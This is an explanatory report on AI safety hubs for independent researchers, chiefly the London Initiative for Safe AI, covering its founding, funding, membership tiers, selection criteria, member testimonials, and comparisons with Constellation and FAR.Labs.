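# Hub memberships for independent AI safety researchers

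## Independent researchers and the founding of LISA

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most AI safety researchers work or study at an AI company, a university, a government institute or a nonprofit. Independent researchers have no such position and support their work with grants or savings, often working from home.

AI safety hubs are shared workplaces that admit only people and organisations from that field, and they exist partly for independent researchers. A membership gives a researcher some use of the desks and the company of the others who work there. One of the best-documented hubs is run by the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity, and has been open since September 2023.

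Small grants usually fund this kind of independent work. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to the field's funders, lists one fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and is now in transition, so its money may come late. Manifund, a platform that publishes grant proposals, can be faster. Its "regrantors", who each decide independently what to fund, can decide on a grant within days.

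### What a grant does not buy

A grant gives an independent researcher an income but little else that a job provides. The most obvious thing missing is a place to work, though a desk is also the easiest to find, since public libraries have them for free.

Colleagues are harder to find. In LISA's founding announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues give examples of what a lone researcher misses, such as someone to help install a package in PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks, or someone with ten minutes to challenge a new idea about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. An employee can ask a coworker for this kind of help. A researcher who rents a desk in an ordinary office can't, because the people nearby work in other fields. Some conversations about AI risk also raise security concerns, so an open room full of strangers is a bad place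 to have them.

Independent researchers also lack the accountability that comes with supervision. A manager or doctoral supervisor notices when a project has stalled and can tell the researcher to drop it. A funder may see only the application and, months later, a report, so a person on a grant can spend a long time on a bad idea without anyone objecting.

A university or company affiliation listed on a paper also shows readers that somebody has vetted the author, and it helps the author get invitations and introductions. Fox and colleagues add that small organizations struggle to attract speakers or fill a workshop until they reach a certain size.

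The last problem is paperwork. An employer runs the payroll and has the legal standing to receive a grant, while an informal group of researchers has to set up a company or charity first. One way to avoid this is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and administers the money for people who have no legal entity. Another is an employer of record, which formally employs someone so that they have a contract and a payslip. Visas are a related problem, since many British work visas require a sponsoring employer, which a grant doesn't provide. At its launch LISA offered immigration support and marked both fiscal sponsorship and the employer-of-record service as "upcoming".

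Fox and colleagues claim, without qualification or data, that researchers working alone are less productive. This is plausible, but they had just opened an office and so had an interest in saying it. More oddly, they conclude that support should go mostly to researchers who already have mentors or collaborators, or to those with an exceptional record who would work well once they met some. This gives the lowest priority to researchers with no contacts and a thin record, who are probably the most isolated.

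### What makes a hub different

A hub selects its members, whereas a commercial coworking office rents desks to anyone who can pay. Hub members who pay a fee are paying to work alongside the other people admitted. According to Fox and colleagues, no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals when LISA launched.

A training programme has a curriculum or a mentor, a cohort that starts together, and an end date, while hub members bring their own projects and can stay on after a programme would have ended. Unlike a job, a hub membership comes with no salary or boss, and LISA's *Membership overview* describes its basic individual tier as one for people whose main workplace is elsewhere.

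In practice the categories overlap, because hubs rent space to training programmes and employers. Someone working at LISA might be a student on a ten-week course, an employee of a company in the building, or a person on a six-month grant with no employer.

### From Moorgate to Shoreditch

LISA grew out of MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In spring 2023, MATS had a workspace at Moorgate, in the City of London, that other groups also used. One was ARENA, a training course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. Callum McDougall, who ran ARENA, recalls in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the course's second run shared offices with MATS participants and benefited a lot from the talks and discussions there.

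Most of LISA's team also came from MATS. LISA's funding appeal on Manifund lists six people. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith were co-directors of MATS, Mike Brozowski had managed its business operations in London, and Joe Murray had worked on operations there. James Fox, the research director, was finishing an Oxford doctorate on technical AI safety, and Nina Wolff-Ingham managed the office.

They had seen many strong researchers finish MATS or a relevant doctorate and fail to find a post, because the field had more such researchers than jobs. The hub was meant to solve this problem. Some of these researchers would carry on alone if given a reason. London suited the plan because, in Fox and colleagues' account, it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had plenty of researchers and engineers whose visas or families kept them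 from moving to California, and Britain's immigration rules were easier than America's.

The founders incorporated a company on 19 June 2023 and date the opening of the research centre to September, but not everyone who was there agrees on when LISA began. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, Rusheb Shah, who later joined the research organisation Apollo, remembers taking ARENA at "the LISA office in moorgate". The course provider BlueDot Impact also counts Moorgate as its first LISA address.

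LISA's opening date affects how much credit it can take for early papers. Its appeal lists five papers under its record since September 2023, all with authors who worked mainly from its offices. Four of the five, including *The Reversal Curse* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came out that same month. Machine-learning papers rarely take less than a month to write, so most of the work on those four must predate the official opening. If a shared workspace helped their authors, it was probably the earlier one.

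LISA's next premises were in Whitechapel, where it was a tenant of Techspace, a commercial provider of shared offices. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of company filings, lists the company's registered address as Techspace on Commercial Road until March 2024. By early 2025 LISA had moved to the Old Street area of Shoreditch, and its address is now 25 Holywell Row.

### A charity with a chief executive

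On 25 July 2024 the company adopted new articles, and Fox, Brozowski and Smith resigned as directors, which took both of LISA's executive directors off the board. The company registered as a charity on 14 January 2025. The Charity Commission's register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* (LISA's legal name), lists the charity's objects as advancing public education in AI safety, including through research, and protecting the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. The objects do not mention independent researchers.

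The entry names five trustees, including the chair, Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister. Kidd is the only one from the founding team. Another, Adam Gleave, is from FAR AI, a research organisation in California that runs its own hub. A sixth trustee, Connor Campbell, joined in March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

Within weeks of registration, LISA was advertising for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, with applications due in late February 2025. The chief executive would lead five full-time staff, raise money, coordinate admissions and answer to the trustees. In the advert, LISA called the coworking space its "primary project" and said there was scope for new programmes. Krzysztof Bar was chief executive by December 2026.

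### Who works there

LISA's first organisational tenants included BlueDot Impact, the interpretability company Leap Labs, and Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. The heads of member organisations sat on an advisory board that helped decide who else to admit.

Programmes come and go with their cohorts. Besides ARENA, the 2025 advert named:

- the MATS extension, in which MATS participants carry on with their projects;
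- LASR Labs, where small teams write a research paper under supervision;
- the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings in researchers from other disciplines;
- Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship;
- Catalyze Impact, which helps people to start AI safety organisations.

Individuals make up the rest, and most of those LISA has described are not strictly independent. The founding announcement lists remote workers with ties to Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and several other institutions, and lastly "several funded Independent researchers". The 2025 advert mentions individuals affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. A remote employee of Anthropic may well be lonely, but they have a manager and a salary, so a hub does less for them than for someone with neither. Praise from affiliated members is therefore weak evidence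 of how much a hub helps independent researchers.

Tenants also leave. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an invitation from 2026, announced that most of its staff were moving to San Francisco to build an office there, after three years at LISA and three addresses. When an anchor tenant leaves, the hub loses some rent and the other members lose colleagues, and an independent researcher has no say in the decision.

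### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy has been the main visible funder since. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but the grants below all appear under the old name.

| Grant | In dollars | Purpose | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $237,000 | $237,000 | General support | |
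| £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | The London coworking space | |
| £563,600 | $739,105 | General support | July 2024 |
| £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support | March 2025 |

The grants total about $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy filed the smallest under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The £640,000 grant and the later ones came from its budget for "capacity building", which means increasing the number of people and organisations in a field. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) dates one award to July 2024, and Open Philanthropy describes that award as a follow-up to support in November 2023. The largest grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), came two months after the charity was registered, while it was looking for a chief executive.

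LISA's first accounts, which run to 30 June 2024, help explain why fundraising was so prominent in that job description. Endole lists total assets of £517,020 and liabilities of about £214,000, leaving net assets of £303,040. Only about £26,000 of the total assets was cash in the bank, and the £563,600 grant arrived the following month. The balance sheet covers a single day, and the rest may have been in deposits or owed to LISA by others, but on these figures LISA could not have gone long without its main funder. It had promised individual researchers "financial stability" but could offer them only as much as it had itself, and the advert asked the new chief executive to widen the donor base.

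### King's Cross

In December 2026 LISA agreed to lease 82,000 square feet at Tribeca, a campus that the developer Reef + Partners is building with BlackRock Real Estate, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). The article's links suggest that it is a repost from the property news site Bisnow. LISA signed before the space was ready and plans to move into six floors of a building called The Reflector during 2027. Bar said that LISA had "already outgrown its current space" and that the new one would have room for organisations "that do not exist yet".

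In *Reflector @ Tribeca*, JLL, the building's letting agent, counts 33,208 square feet as roughly 308 desks. At that ratio, 82,000 square feet would hold about 760 desks, before LISA sets aside any space for events or meeting rooms. LISA's early appeal for funds assumed an office for 120 researchers.

OpenAI's first dedicated London office, also in King's Cross, covers 88,500 square feet, according to its lawyers, Osborne Clarke (2026). LISA, a charity that had five employees at the start of 2025, will occupy nearly as much space as OpenAI has taken for its research, engineering, policy and sales staff in the city. Most of LISA's space will presumably go to tenants, and rent from organisations could make it less dependent on grants. But if AI safety in Britain grows more slowly than Bar expects, the charity could be left with several empty floors. La Vie Zine does not report the rent or who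 is paying for the fit-out.

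## What LISA offers members and how it selects them

The King's Cross building could hold several times as many researchers as LISA first planned for. But under LISA's published terms at the end of 2025, an independent researcher could not apply for a full-time desk there. LISA initially offered individuals a resident membership but later dropped it.

### Four types of member

An early version of LISA's membership overview listed affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation members. Residents, who received the most, could use a private or open-plan desk at any hour, eat lunch and dinner at the office, book meeting rooms and bring in visitors. LISA also helped them with immigration and accommodation. Affiliates could come to talks and workshops but had no regular desk. Early speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

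Visiting membership was for occasional use. LISA expected many applications from foreign researchers spending a short time in London, and from experts in Britain who wanted the office once or twice a week.

| Member | What they received | Listed at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Talks, workshops and other events | No |
| Visiting | Communal areas, bookable coworking space and an invitation to LISA's Slack group | Yes |
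| Resident | A desk with 24-hour access, meals, meeting rooms and practical support | No |
| Organisation | Fixed desks and hot desks for its people, private offices if available, and space to run events and programmes | Yes |

### Getting a full-time desk

In its terms from the end of 2025, LISA still mentions "resident privileges", but only people from member organisations get them. Individuals can take a visiting membership, which is meant for those "whose primary working environment is elsewhere". A researcher who works from home arguably fits that description, so visiting membership could give them some company each week, though it would not give them an office.

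LISA gives no reason for the change. Money and space were probably factors, since an organisation can pay for ten desks at once, and a programme brings in people it has already vetted. The timing is also unclear. In April 2025, LISA still counted independent researchers among the people at its centre. According to its events calendar, it was still granting official membership to individuals in May 2026, though these may all have been visitors. LISA may also make exceptions privately.

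Someone with no employer can still work at LISA full time by joining a programme. LASR Labs will host its participants there for 13 weeks from January 2027. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers coworking and meals at LISA and a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. About 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions, which last up to six months and include workspace. A fellow who gets an extension could therefore have somewhere to work for about eight months in total.

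LISA offers the programmes it hosts much the same things residents used to get: a full workstation with a 32-inch monitor, 24-hour access, lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and credits for meeting rooms. But the programme chooses the people and sets the date they leave.

Independent researchers could also start an organisation and apply through it. LISA's terms set no minimum size, so two or three people would presumably be enough, if they were willing to do the paperwork of running it.

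### Fees and the cost of a place

At launch, Fox and colleagues said that LISA charged long-term residents to cover its costs, at rates that depended on their circumstances, and hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free. They encouraged researchers who could not afford the fee to get in touch anyway, because LISA did not want money to keep good people out. They did not state the rates or the criteria for a reduction. One anonymous member wrote in LISA's testimonials that the high fees deterred many people.

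LISA's funding appeal helps to explain those fees. It set out three possible annual budgets for an office with room for 120 researchers.

| Budget | Cost per year | Cost per place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1.22 million | about $10,000 | Staff wages and minimal office functions |
| Core | $2.28 million | $19,000 | Basic, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations |
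| Core and fellowships | $3.74 million | | Core, plus ten research fellowships |

Six months in a Basic place at full cost would use up an entire $5,000 grant. Both per-place figures assume a full office. If only 80 people had come and the costs had stayed the same, a Basic place would have cost about $15,000.

The $19,000 figure is an average across all 120 researchers, but only some of them get the subsidy. Moving from Basic to Core adds $1.06 million, all of it for individuals and new organisations. If half of the researchers had qualified, LISA would have spent nearly $28,000 a year on each one who qualified, including their share of the basic costs.

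LISA could not have paid for this from its early grants. Open Philanthropy's £640,000 grant for the coworking space, spread over two years, comes to about $410,000 a year, a third of the Basic budget. The rest had to come from fees and other grants.

### How LISA chooses members

LISA has said most about selection for its early scheme, particularly for residents. People applied through a form, and LISA's research director, operations director and advisory board decided whom to admit. The board consisted of the heads of member organisations, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Callum McDougall of ARENA. By early 2025 the process had changed at least a little, since LISA wanted its new chief executive to coordinate admissions.

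Giving tenants a say in selection is useful because they know the field and will share the office with new members. But tenants also have their own interests, and the head of a research company might favour applicants the company could hire or who work on similar problems. The board was made up of organisations, so independent researchers had no seat on it.

The board and directors judged applicants on three things:

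- **Alignment with LISA's mission.** This means, roughly, that the work should make advanced AI safer. It need not be technical. When a reader of the launch announcement raised the balance between technical and policy work, LISA replied that it had no rigid split between them.
- **Research competence.** LISA said it would "predominantly" admit as residents only people with a track record of good AI safety research or "a convincing reference".
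- **Cultural fit.** LISA looked for humility and curiosity, but did not explain how it would recognise them in an application.

Cultural fit is the vaguest of these tests and the easiest to misuse, because a group of tenants can assume that people fit just because they are similar to the group. LISA did say it would guard against groupthink and support a wide range of research.

References matter most for independent researchers. LISA said it would ask for them, where applicable, from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and industry employers, all of whom have supervised the applicant. A self-taught researcher who has worked alone may have no such person to ask, and would have to rely on published work. The word "predominantly" allows exceptions, but an applicant can't count on getting one.

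In its terms from the end of 2025, LISA also reserves the right to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from individuals, whole organisations, single employees of a member organisation and participants in the middle of a programme. The clause doesn't specify grounds, a notice period or an appeal process. A shared office needs some way to remove people who behave badly, and a charity that handles sensitive conversations may want to act quickly. Still, an independent researcher could suddenly lose their whole professional circle, whereas an employee who loses their desk at LISA keeps their job and colleagues.

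### Why lone researchers should need a hub

In LISA's argument for supporting individuals, Fox and colleagues call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not agreed on a framework, and say that the most useful lines of research may not exist yet. They therefore want many approaches to run at the same time, including some that companies, universities and governments neglect. With a wide enough spread, some should succeed, whereas everyone would fail if they all pursued one approach and it turned out to be wrong.

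This requires good researchers outside the established institutions, and LISA's founders had met many of them at MATS. Fox and colleagues think that working alone makes these researchers less productive and leaves them with nobody to keep them motivated or challenge their ideas. Independent researchers can't easily solve this themselves, but a hub gives them peers, accountability and "collective recognition".

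Each step is reasonable, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Even if peers make researchers more productive, researchers don't necessarily need a permanent desk beside them, since a weekly visit or a good online group might provide most of the benefit. LISA's current terms make more sense on this view than on the one it put forward at launch.

There is also some tension between wanting many different approaches and putting everyone in the same place, since people who eat lunch together and hear the same talks may well start to agree with each other. Fox and colleagues expect some of the ideas at LISA to fail, and treat this as a sign that LISA is supporting a wide enough range. That is a sensible attitude to research, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell a well-spread portfolio from a weak one.

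### Two kinds of accountability

LISA promised accountability to "individual researchers and new small organisations", but it planned very different amounts of it for different people.

LISA planned to "routinely evaluate" the impact of ordinary residents to check that it was still the best place for their work. This resembles deciding whether to renew a lease. It doesn't replace a manager, though it might identify a resident who had produced nothing in a year.

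LISA planned closer supervision only for its Research Fellows, who would already have shown evidence of high-impact research, for instance at MATS or during a doctorate. LISA would fund them for a year at a time. They would meet the research director every two weeks for criticism and mentoring, and report on their progress every three months.

The fellowships would have added $1.46 million to LISA's annual budget. LISA budgeted about $100,000 for each of ten fellows, or $1 million in total. The remaining $460,000 may have been for staff and other costs of running the scheme. LISA offered further details on request.

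LISA probably never awarded any of the planned fellowships. The full plan would have cost $3.74 million for one year, more than the total of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to LISA. When LISA described its work to chief executive candidates in 2025, it did not mention fellows.

It is less clear whether LISA carried out the impact reviews for residents. It has published no results from them, and in September 2025 the Charity Commission's register had no information on the charity's activities. LISA wanted its chief executive to produce "impact analyses", but these could equally be reports to funders about LISA itself. Once LISA stopped offering resident membership to individuals, it had few independent researchers left to review, and organisations and programmes supervise their own people.

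That leaves informal accountability, which comes from sitting near people who will ask how the work is going. A hub can provide this without reviews, and at least one member, a researcher at Lancaster University, told LISA that it helped. But it mostly affects whether people work, and has less effect on whether they work on the right thing.

### Affiliation and paperwork

LISA seems to use "collective recognition" to mean the standing that comes with a known affiliation. It gives only weak evidence that members gain this. LISA does not claim that any of the five papers in its funding appeal listed it as an affiliation. Its testimonials page lists the named contributors under other organisations, such as Anthropic, Apollo, MATS and Lancaster University, whose names probably carry more weight with readers than LISA's. An independent researcher has no other affiliation and so might gain more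 from LISA's name, if LISA lets members list it as their affiliation. Its published terms don't cover this.

LISA also planned at launch to offer fiscal sponsorship and an employer-of-record service, but there is little sign of either. LISA did not mention them in the 2025 advert, and by the end of that year did not list them among the benefits of any membership. They may be available on request, but it seems more likely that LISA dropped the idea or never acted on it.

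### Who gets priority

LISA looked for people who already had mentors or collaborators because it could supply peers but had no money for mentors. It made an exception for people with outstanding records because it expected them to work well once they met new collaborators. The preference seems to pass over those with the most to gain from a hub. Fox and colleagues partly answer this concern by saying that even the researchers they favour lack a supportive community from day to day. On this view, researchers need a hub as well as a mentor, because a mentor on a fortnightly video call can direct a project but can't help with a bug as soon as it appears.

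LISA also worried about choosing the wrong members. The first risk Fox and colleagues discuss is that the people they support might "underperform expectations", and careful selection is one of their remedies. A weak member takes up a desk and makes LISA less attractive to strong members, who may have well-paid offers elsewhere.

These are better reasons to expect that applicants will do good research than to expect that the hub will make much difference to them. For example, one imaginary applicant has a mentor and would write four good papers in two years at home, or five at LISA. Another knows nobody and would write one at home, or three at LISA. The first would look better in a funding appeal, but the second would gain twice as much from membership. LISA's selection rule favours the first. To justify that, LISA would have to believe that isolated applicants usually gain little, perhaps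 because whatever isolates many of them also makes their work weak. That may be true, but LISA offers no evidence for it, and it would weaken the claim that isolation itself holds people back.

The rule makes more sense if LISA sees membership as a way to help people get jobs. Fox and colleagues consider the objection that the best researchers, a few of whom may account for most of the field's impact, will all end up in industry anyway. They reply that LISA's mission includes helping residents get AI safety jobs, and that some research has no place in industry and needs one elsewhere. A few months among potential colleagues could be enough to get a job for someone who is nearly employable. Someone who is further from a job, or who wants to stay independent, would probably have to get into a programme such as Pivotal's first. That would give them a mentor, a reference and a temporary desk,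 but programmes also select their participants.

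## What members say about working at LISA

LISA has published statements from eleven individuals and five organisations about its office. Most seem to date from late 2023, when the hub was a few months old and individuals could still get a full-time desk. Only one of the eleven individuals, Hoagy Cunningham, says he was an independent researcher when he arrived.

### Hoagy Cunningham

In spring 2023 Cunningham was living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and finishing his first research project. He told LISA that he was not particularly satisfied with his work and felt "rather lonely", with few people to discuss it with. He had been working in the British Library, which suited him from day to day, but he hardly spoke to anyone there and weeks passed with little progress. He also couldn't work late or at weekends.

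Around April, Cunningham started coming to the Moorgate workspace that preceded LISA. He felt healthier and more productive, and soon understood much better what other junior researchers were doing. But he thinks the conversations mattered more than the productivity. Some were about *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper on how a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. He began to work on the problem and emailed his thoughts to a researcher called Beren, who put him in touch with Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had already made progress in the same direction but had no time to continue, so Cunningham took over.

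The method used sparse autoencoders, each a second network that learns to represent the first one's activity using only a few features at a time from a large set. This makes each feature easier to interpret. Sharkey became Cunningham's mentor at MATS that summer, and in September Cunningham and his collaborators published what he calls the first paper on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's interpretability team cited the group's earlier posts, and by the end of the year the company had offered Cunningham a job.

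His record on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as Hoagy, is consistent with this account. He posted two replications of earlier work on sparse coding in June 2023, new results in July and the paper in September. These four posts got 24, 52, 57 and 159 points, while his previous four got between 10 and 23 each. Points are a crude measure of quality, and by then he had co-authors and a mentor as well as an office. In a later comment, he calls Anthropic's interpretability group "my old team", so he evidently took the job.

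Cunningham also estimated that without the office he would have had perhaps a 50% chance of getting into MATS, with probably much worse output and little prospect of a job offer in that round. He thought he would then have spent perhaps another six months on independent research. So by his own estimate, going without the office would probably have delayed his career rather than ended it. Avoiding that delay is still a very good return on $2,500, which is what three months would have cost at the $10,000 a year that LISA later budgeted for a basic place.

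His account is less clear about which part of working at the office helped him. He found his mentor by email, which he could have done from the library, although without the conversations at Moorgate he might have had nothing to write about. He also sat among a cohort of MATS participants, many of them at a similar stage. A visiting member who comes in once a week might not benefit as much.

### What other members gained

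Sohaib Imran, a Lancaster University researcher who was working remotely, told LISA that he had struggled with productivity for a while. He estimated that working at the hub had raised it by nearly 50%. That figure seems to refer mostly to hours rather than results, because he went on to say that working more hours was not the only benefit. He said he works best around colleagues because they maintain "a helpful illusion of accountability". He also valued the lunchtime talks on Tuesdays and Thursdays, where he could speak to senior researchers. He was planning a paper on how much language models know about their own situation.

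Callum McDougall of ARENA prepared with Cunningham for interviews at Anthropic. Both received offers, and McDougall was "confident" that he would not have received his without the office and its community.

Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR AI, says in his statement to LISA that he could ask Arthur Conmy questions in person while studying one of Conmy's papers for a follow-up project. He also describes useful conversations about autoencoders with Cunningham, who only months earlier had lacked people to talk to.

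An anonymous MATS scholar found LISA significantly better than working at home or at LEAH, another London workspace. The scholar had a paper accepted to a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and went on to a larger project with other LISA members. The same scholar complained that the fees limited the value of the network. Another anonymous researcher, who worked for an organisation, said LISA introduced them to people in government and supplied plenty of Diet Coke. Simon Lermen, who was at MATS, published a paper during what he called one of his most productive periods.

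| Benefit | Who describes it |
|---|---|
| Relief from loneliness | Cunningham |
| Better working habits or more output | Cunningham, McDougall, Imran, Lermen, both anonymous researchers |
| New ideas | Cunningham, McDougall, Imran, the anonymous researcher at an organisation |
| Useful contacts or collaborators | Cunningham, Miller, Imran, Lermen, both anonymous researchers |
| Help in getting a job | Cunningham, McDougall |
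| Accountability | Imran |

Several people praise the community, but only Cunningham says he had been lonely. Imran is the only one to mention accountability, and he calls it an illusion. Nobody describes a progress review, or a colleague who persuaded them to drop a bad project. This may be because most of them already answered to someone. Imran had a university, Miller had an employer, and the MATS participants had mentors.

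The other individual statements add little on either point. Neel Nanda praised a paper that two of his MATS scholars wrote while using the office. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued that London needed a shared space, ideally one open to people of any affiliation, but he didn't describe working at LISA.

### How far to trust the statements

In its funding appeal, LISA linked to the statements under the words "Researchers like it at LISA" and cited them as "current evidence" that members valued the hub. They show that some members valued it, but not what proportion did, because LISA doesn't say how many people it asked. Researchers who left unhappy, failed to get in or couldn't afford the fee were unlikely to appear among them.

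Some of the speakers also had a stake in LISA. McDougall sat on its advisory board, and according to Fox and colleagues, all the board's members had contributed significantly to founding LISA. Advisory board members wrote four of the five statements from organisations, including McDougall's for ARENA. Adam Gleave of FAR AI visited for several days and said that the community had impressed him. He became a LISA trustee only after saying this, so his good impression may be why he agreed to serve, but he is not a disinterested witness now.

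The productivity estimates have a different weakness. People are likely to look for an office when their work is going badly, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Cunningham arrived near the end of his first project, when he was improving quickly. He couldn't know how he would have done if he had stayed in the library, and Imran had no such comparison either. Both may be right that LISA made them more productive, but a figure such as 50% is a guess.

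Even an accurate estimate of what a member gained could overstate what AI safety gained. MATS has limited places, and Anthropic presumably had limited vacancies. If preparing together helped Cunningham and McDougall get their jobs, two other candidates may have missed out. The field then gains only the difference between what the two pairs of researchers would contribute, which could be small. The work on sparse autoencoders is a similar case, since Anthropic's team was pursuing the same approach that year and would probably have published its results without Cunningham.

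The statements are more useful as a record of events. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs told LISA that her company's first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had met in the office. Henry Sleight of MATS reported that one scholar took a job at a member organisation and that others began projects with LISA members they hadn't worked closely with before. BlueDot Impact found extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government. The speakers knew about these events firsthand, and other people in the building could have contradicted them. Their accounts show that a shared office sometimes leads to jobs and collaborations, but not how often.

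LISA published the complaint about its fees in a funding appeal that asked for money to subsidise desks. The complaint looks especially credible because it criticises LISA, but it also helped LISA argue for the subsidy.

### Accounts that LISA did not collect

No former or rejected member seems to have published a detailed complaint about LISA. That is mildly reassuring, but the field is small, and people may not want to criticise an organisation whose tenants could employ them.

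There is better evidence that, before LISA existed, some researchers wanted what it offers. In early 2023, in the comments on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, an independent researcher in London asked whether anyone wanted to work together in person and exchange regular feedback. The researcher had come close to getting jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture, another London AI company, and found it hard to know when to abandon an idea without advice from more experienced people. Someone suggested a London group on Slack, but the link didn't work. Another independent researcher wanted a group to share routine coding and catch mistakes. A third, a year into the field, cared about stable funding "by far above all else", which a desk doesn't provide.

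The fullest unsolicited account of LISA itself is *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*. Its author was a contractor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety organisation, until September 2023, and then spent several months trying to decide which research was worth doing. A deadline for reconsidering the plan passed with no decision, work slowly "ground to a halt", and the author came to dread sitting down at the desk.

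In January 2024 the author flew to London to take ARENA at LISA, and was soon working more than ten hours a day and enjoying it. Explaining half-formed ideas to people in the office helped turn those ideas into a research project. Mikita Balesni, a researcher at Apollo, then offered to spend a weekend helping build a first version of the experiment. That version worked well enough to show what to do next.

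This is stronger evidence than anything on LISA's own pages, because the author wrote it as a personal review of the year and is frank about failures. It also describes something close to accountability, since Balesni's help forced the author to test a vague idea with an experiment. But the author had a course to follow as well as an office, and says it was a relief to stop trying to settle everything at once. The recovery had also begun before the flight, when the author decided to apply for whatever training was available.

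The author stopped wanting to talk to people because they were embarrassed by how little progress they had made, so at least some of the isolation was a result of the bad work rather than its cause. A researcher in that state might not use a hub membership, but a course with a start date and other participants is harder to avoid.

*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* comes closer to comparing work at home with work in a shared office. Its author did independent research for two months in 2023, the first at home and the second at a desk in a local effective altruism office, and found that the desk "made a lot of difference". Coworkers made the author take breaks, gave quick feedback and listened to the author's frustrations. The second month might have gone better anyway, because the author already had a month's practice. The office was not reserved for AI safety, which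 suggests that much of the benefit comes from friendly company rather than from colleagues in the same field. Money remained a problem, and the author signed up to deliver food after failing to get a grant.

Working around other people would not solve every problem that looks like isolation. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes its author struggling to put in the hours on an interpretability project in Australia after a collaborator had moved to Britain. The author first blamed generally poor productivity, but later decided that the main causes were not knowing how to start and being badly suited to the subject. Things improved when the author took on engineering tasks for the collaborator, still remotely. Even so, the author says that an organisational setting is important for reliably finishing dull work.

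Contacts don't always prevent wasted effort either. In *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, an independent researcher describes consulting several experts, then discovering that other people were already doing the same work but hadn't published it. Each expert knew about their own projects but not the whole field. A hub might make it more likely that a researcher hears about such work over lunch, if the people doing it are members and are free to talk.

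### People who prefer to work alone

Some researchers are independent by choice. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, written some years ago, John Wentworth describes setting his own agenda on about $90,000 a year, with grant applications that each took about a day to write. He presents this as an enviable job. In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn says that people whose agendas are good enough to pursue alone can often get hired, but he thinks independence makes sense when no organisation is working on the topic. He later ran Apollo from LISA's offices.

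*For independent researchers* explains why its writer deliberately stays outside the AI safety community and works on the subject part time. The writer worries that joining would mean drifting towards fashionable topics and hesitating to criticise institutions for fear of losing funding, but staying outside means missing out on the community "somewhat". For someone with these worries, a hub where established organisations help to choose the members could make the problem worse. One commenter disagreed, replying that every field pushes people towards the mainstream and that working alone had left them with less inspiration and motivation.

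Researchers can belong to a hub and still call themselves independent. RogerDearnaley, a former AI engineer, describes himself in his 2026 profile as an independent researcher "at Meridian Impact CIC", which runs a hub in Cambridge. This gives him an affiliation to put beside his name.

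## What other hubs and workplace studies show

Other AI safety hubs also favour organisations and people with a track record. Constellation and FAR.Labs, both in Berkeley, California, have some room for independent researchers but mostly serve other people. CEEALAR, a live-in centre in Blackpool, England, is much more open to people without credentials, but in late 2025 it had only about four months of funding left.

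### Constellation

Constellation has seven floors, and more than 25 organisations work there. Its job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)* reports over 200 users a week and says that staff weigh membership applications on "fit and theory of change". A theory of change is how the applicant expects their work to do good. Constellation's *Programs* says that ongoing access is for "established individuals and organizations" in its network, which rules out most newcomers to the field.

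Outsiders can instead apply for Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, which lasts three to six months and covers travel, housing, meals and a desk. It has no stipend, but Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help find funding for someone who needs it. Fellows must work full time on AI safety and are generally expected to come in at least three days a week, but they set their own hours and have no compulsory activities. Nobody can be a fellow for more than six months in any two years.

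In its 2025 call for applicants, Constellation said that an ideal candidate would already have funding, and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work. LISA's founders had a similar preference. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* lists among its 2024 fellows Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI, who already had plenty of colleagues. The fellowship seems mainly to help people from elsewhere meet the Berkeley community, and an isolated researcher would be isolated again when it ended.

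Constellation will supervise people more closely in its new Founders Residency, which starts in January 2027 with three to six teams. Solo founders can apply. Each team will regularly meet a staff member who knows its work and will have a review around the fourth month. This is a lighter version of what LISA planned for its research fellows, but only for people who have already decided what organisation to build. Constellation won't fund the teams directly or provide fiscal sponsorship.

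### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs comes closest to offering what LISA dropped. FAR AI, which runs the hub, invites applications in *Programs* from any "independent researcher looking for a supportive community". Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. Longer memberships are priced to cover running costs, but FAR AI doesn't state the price. Members get a workstation, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, and regular seminars and social events.

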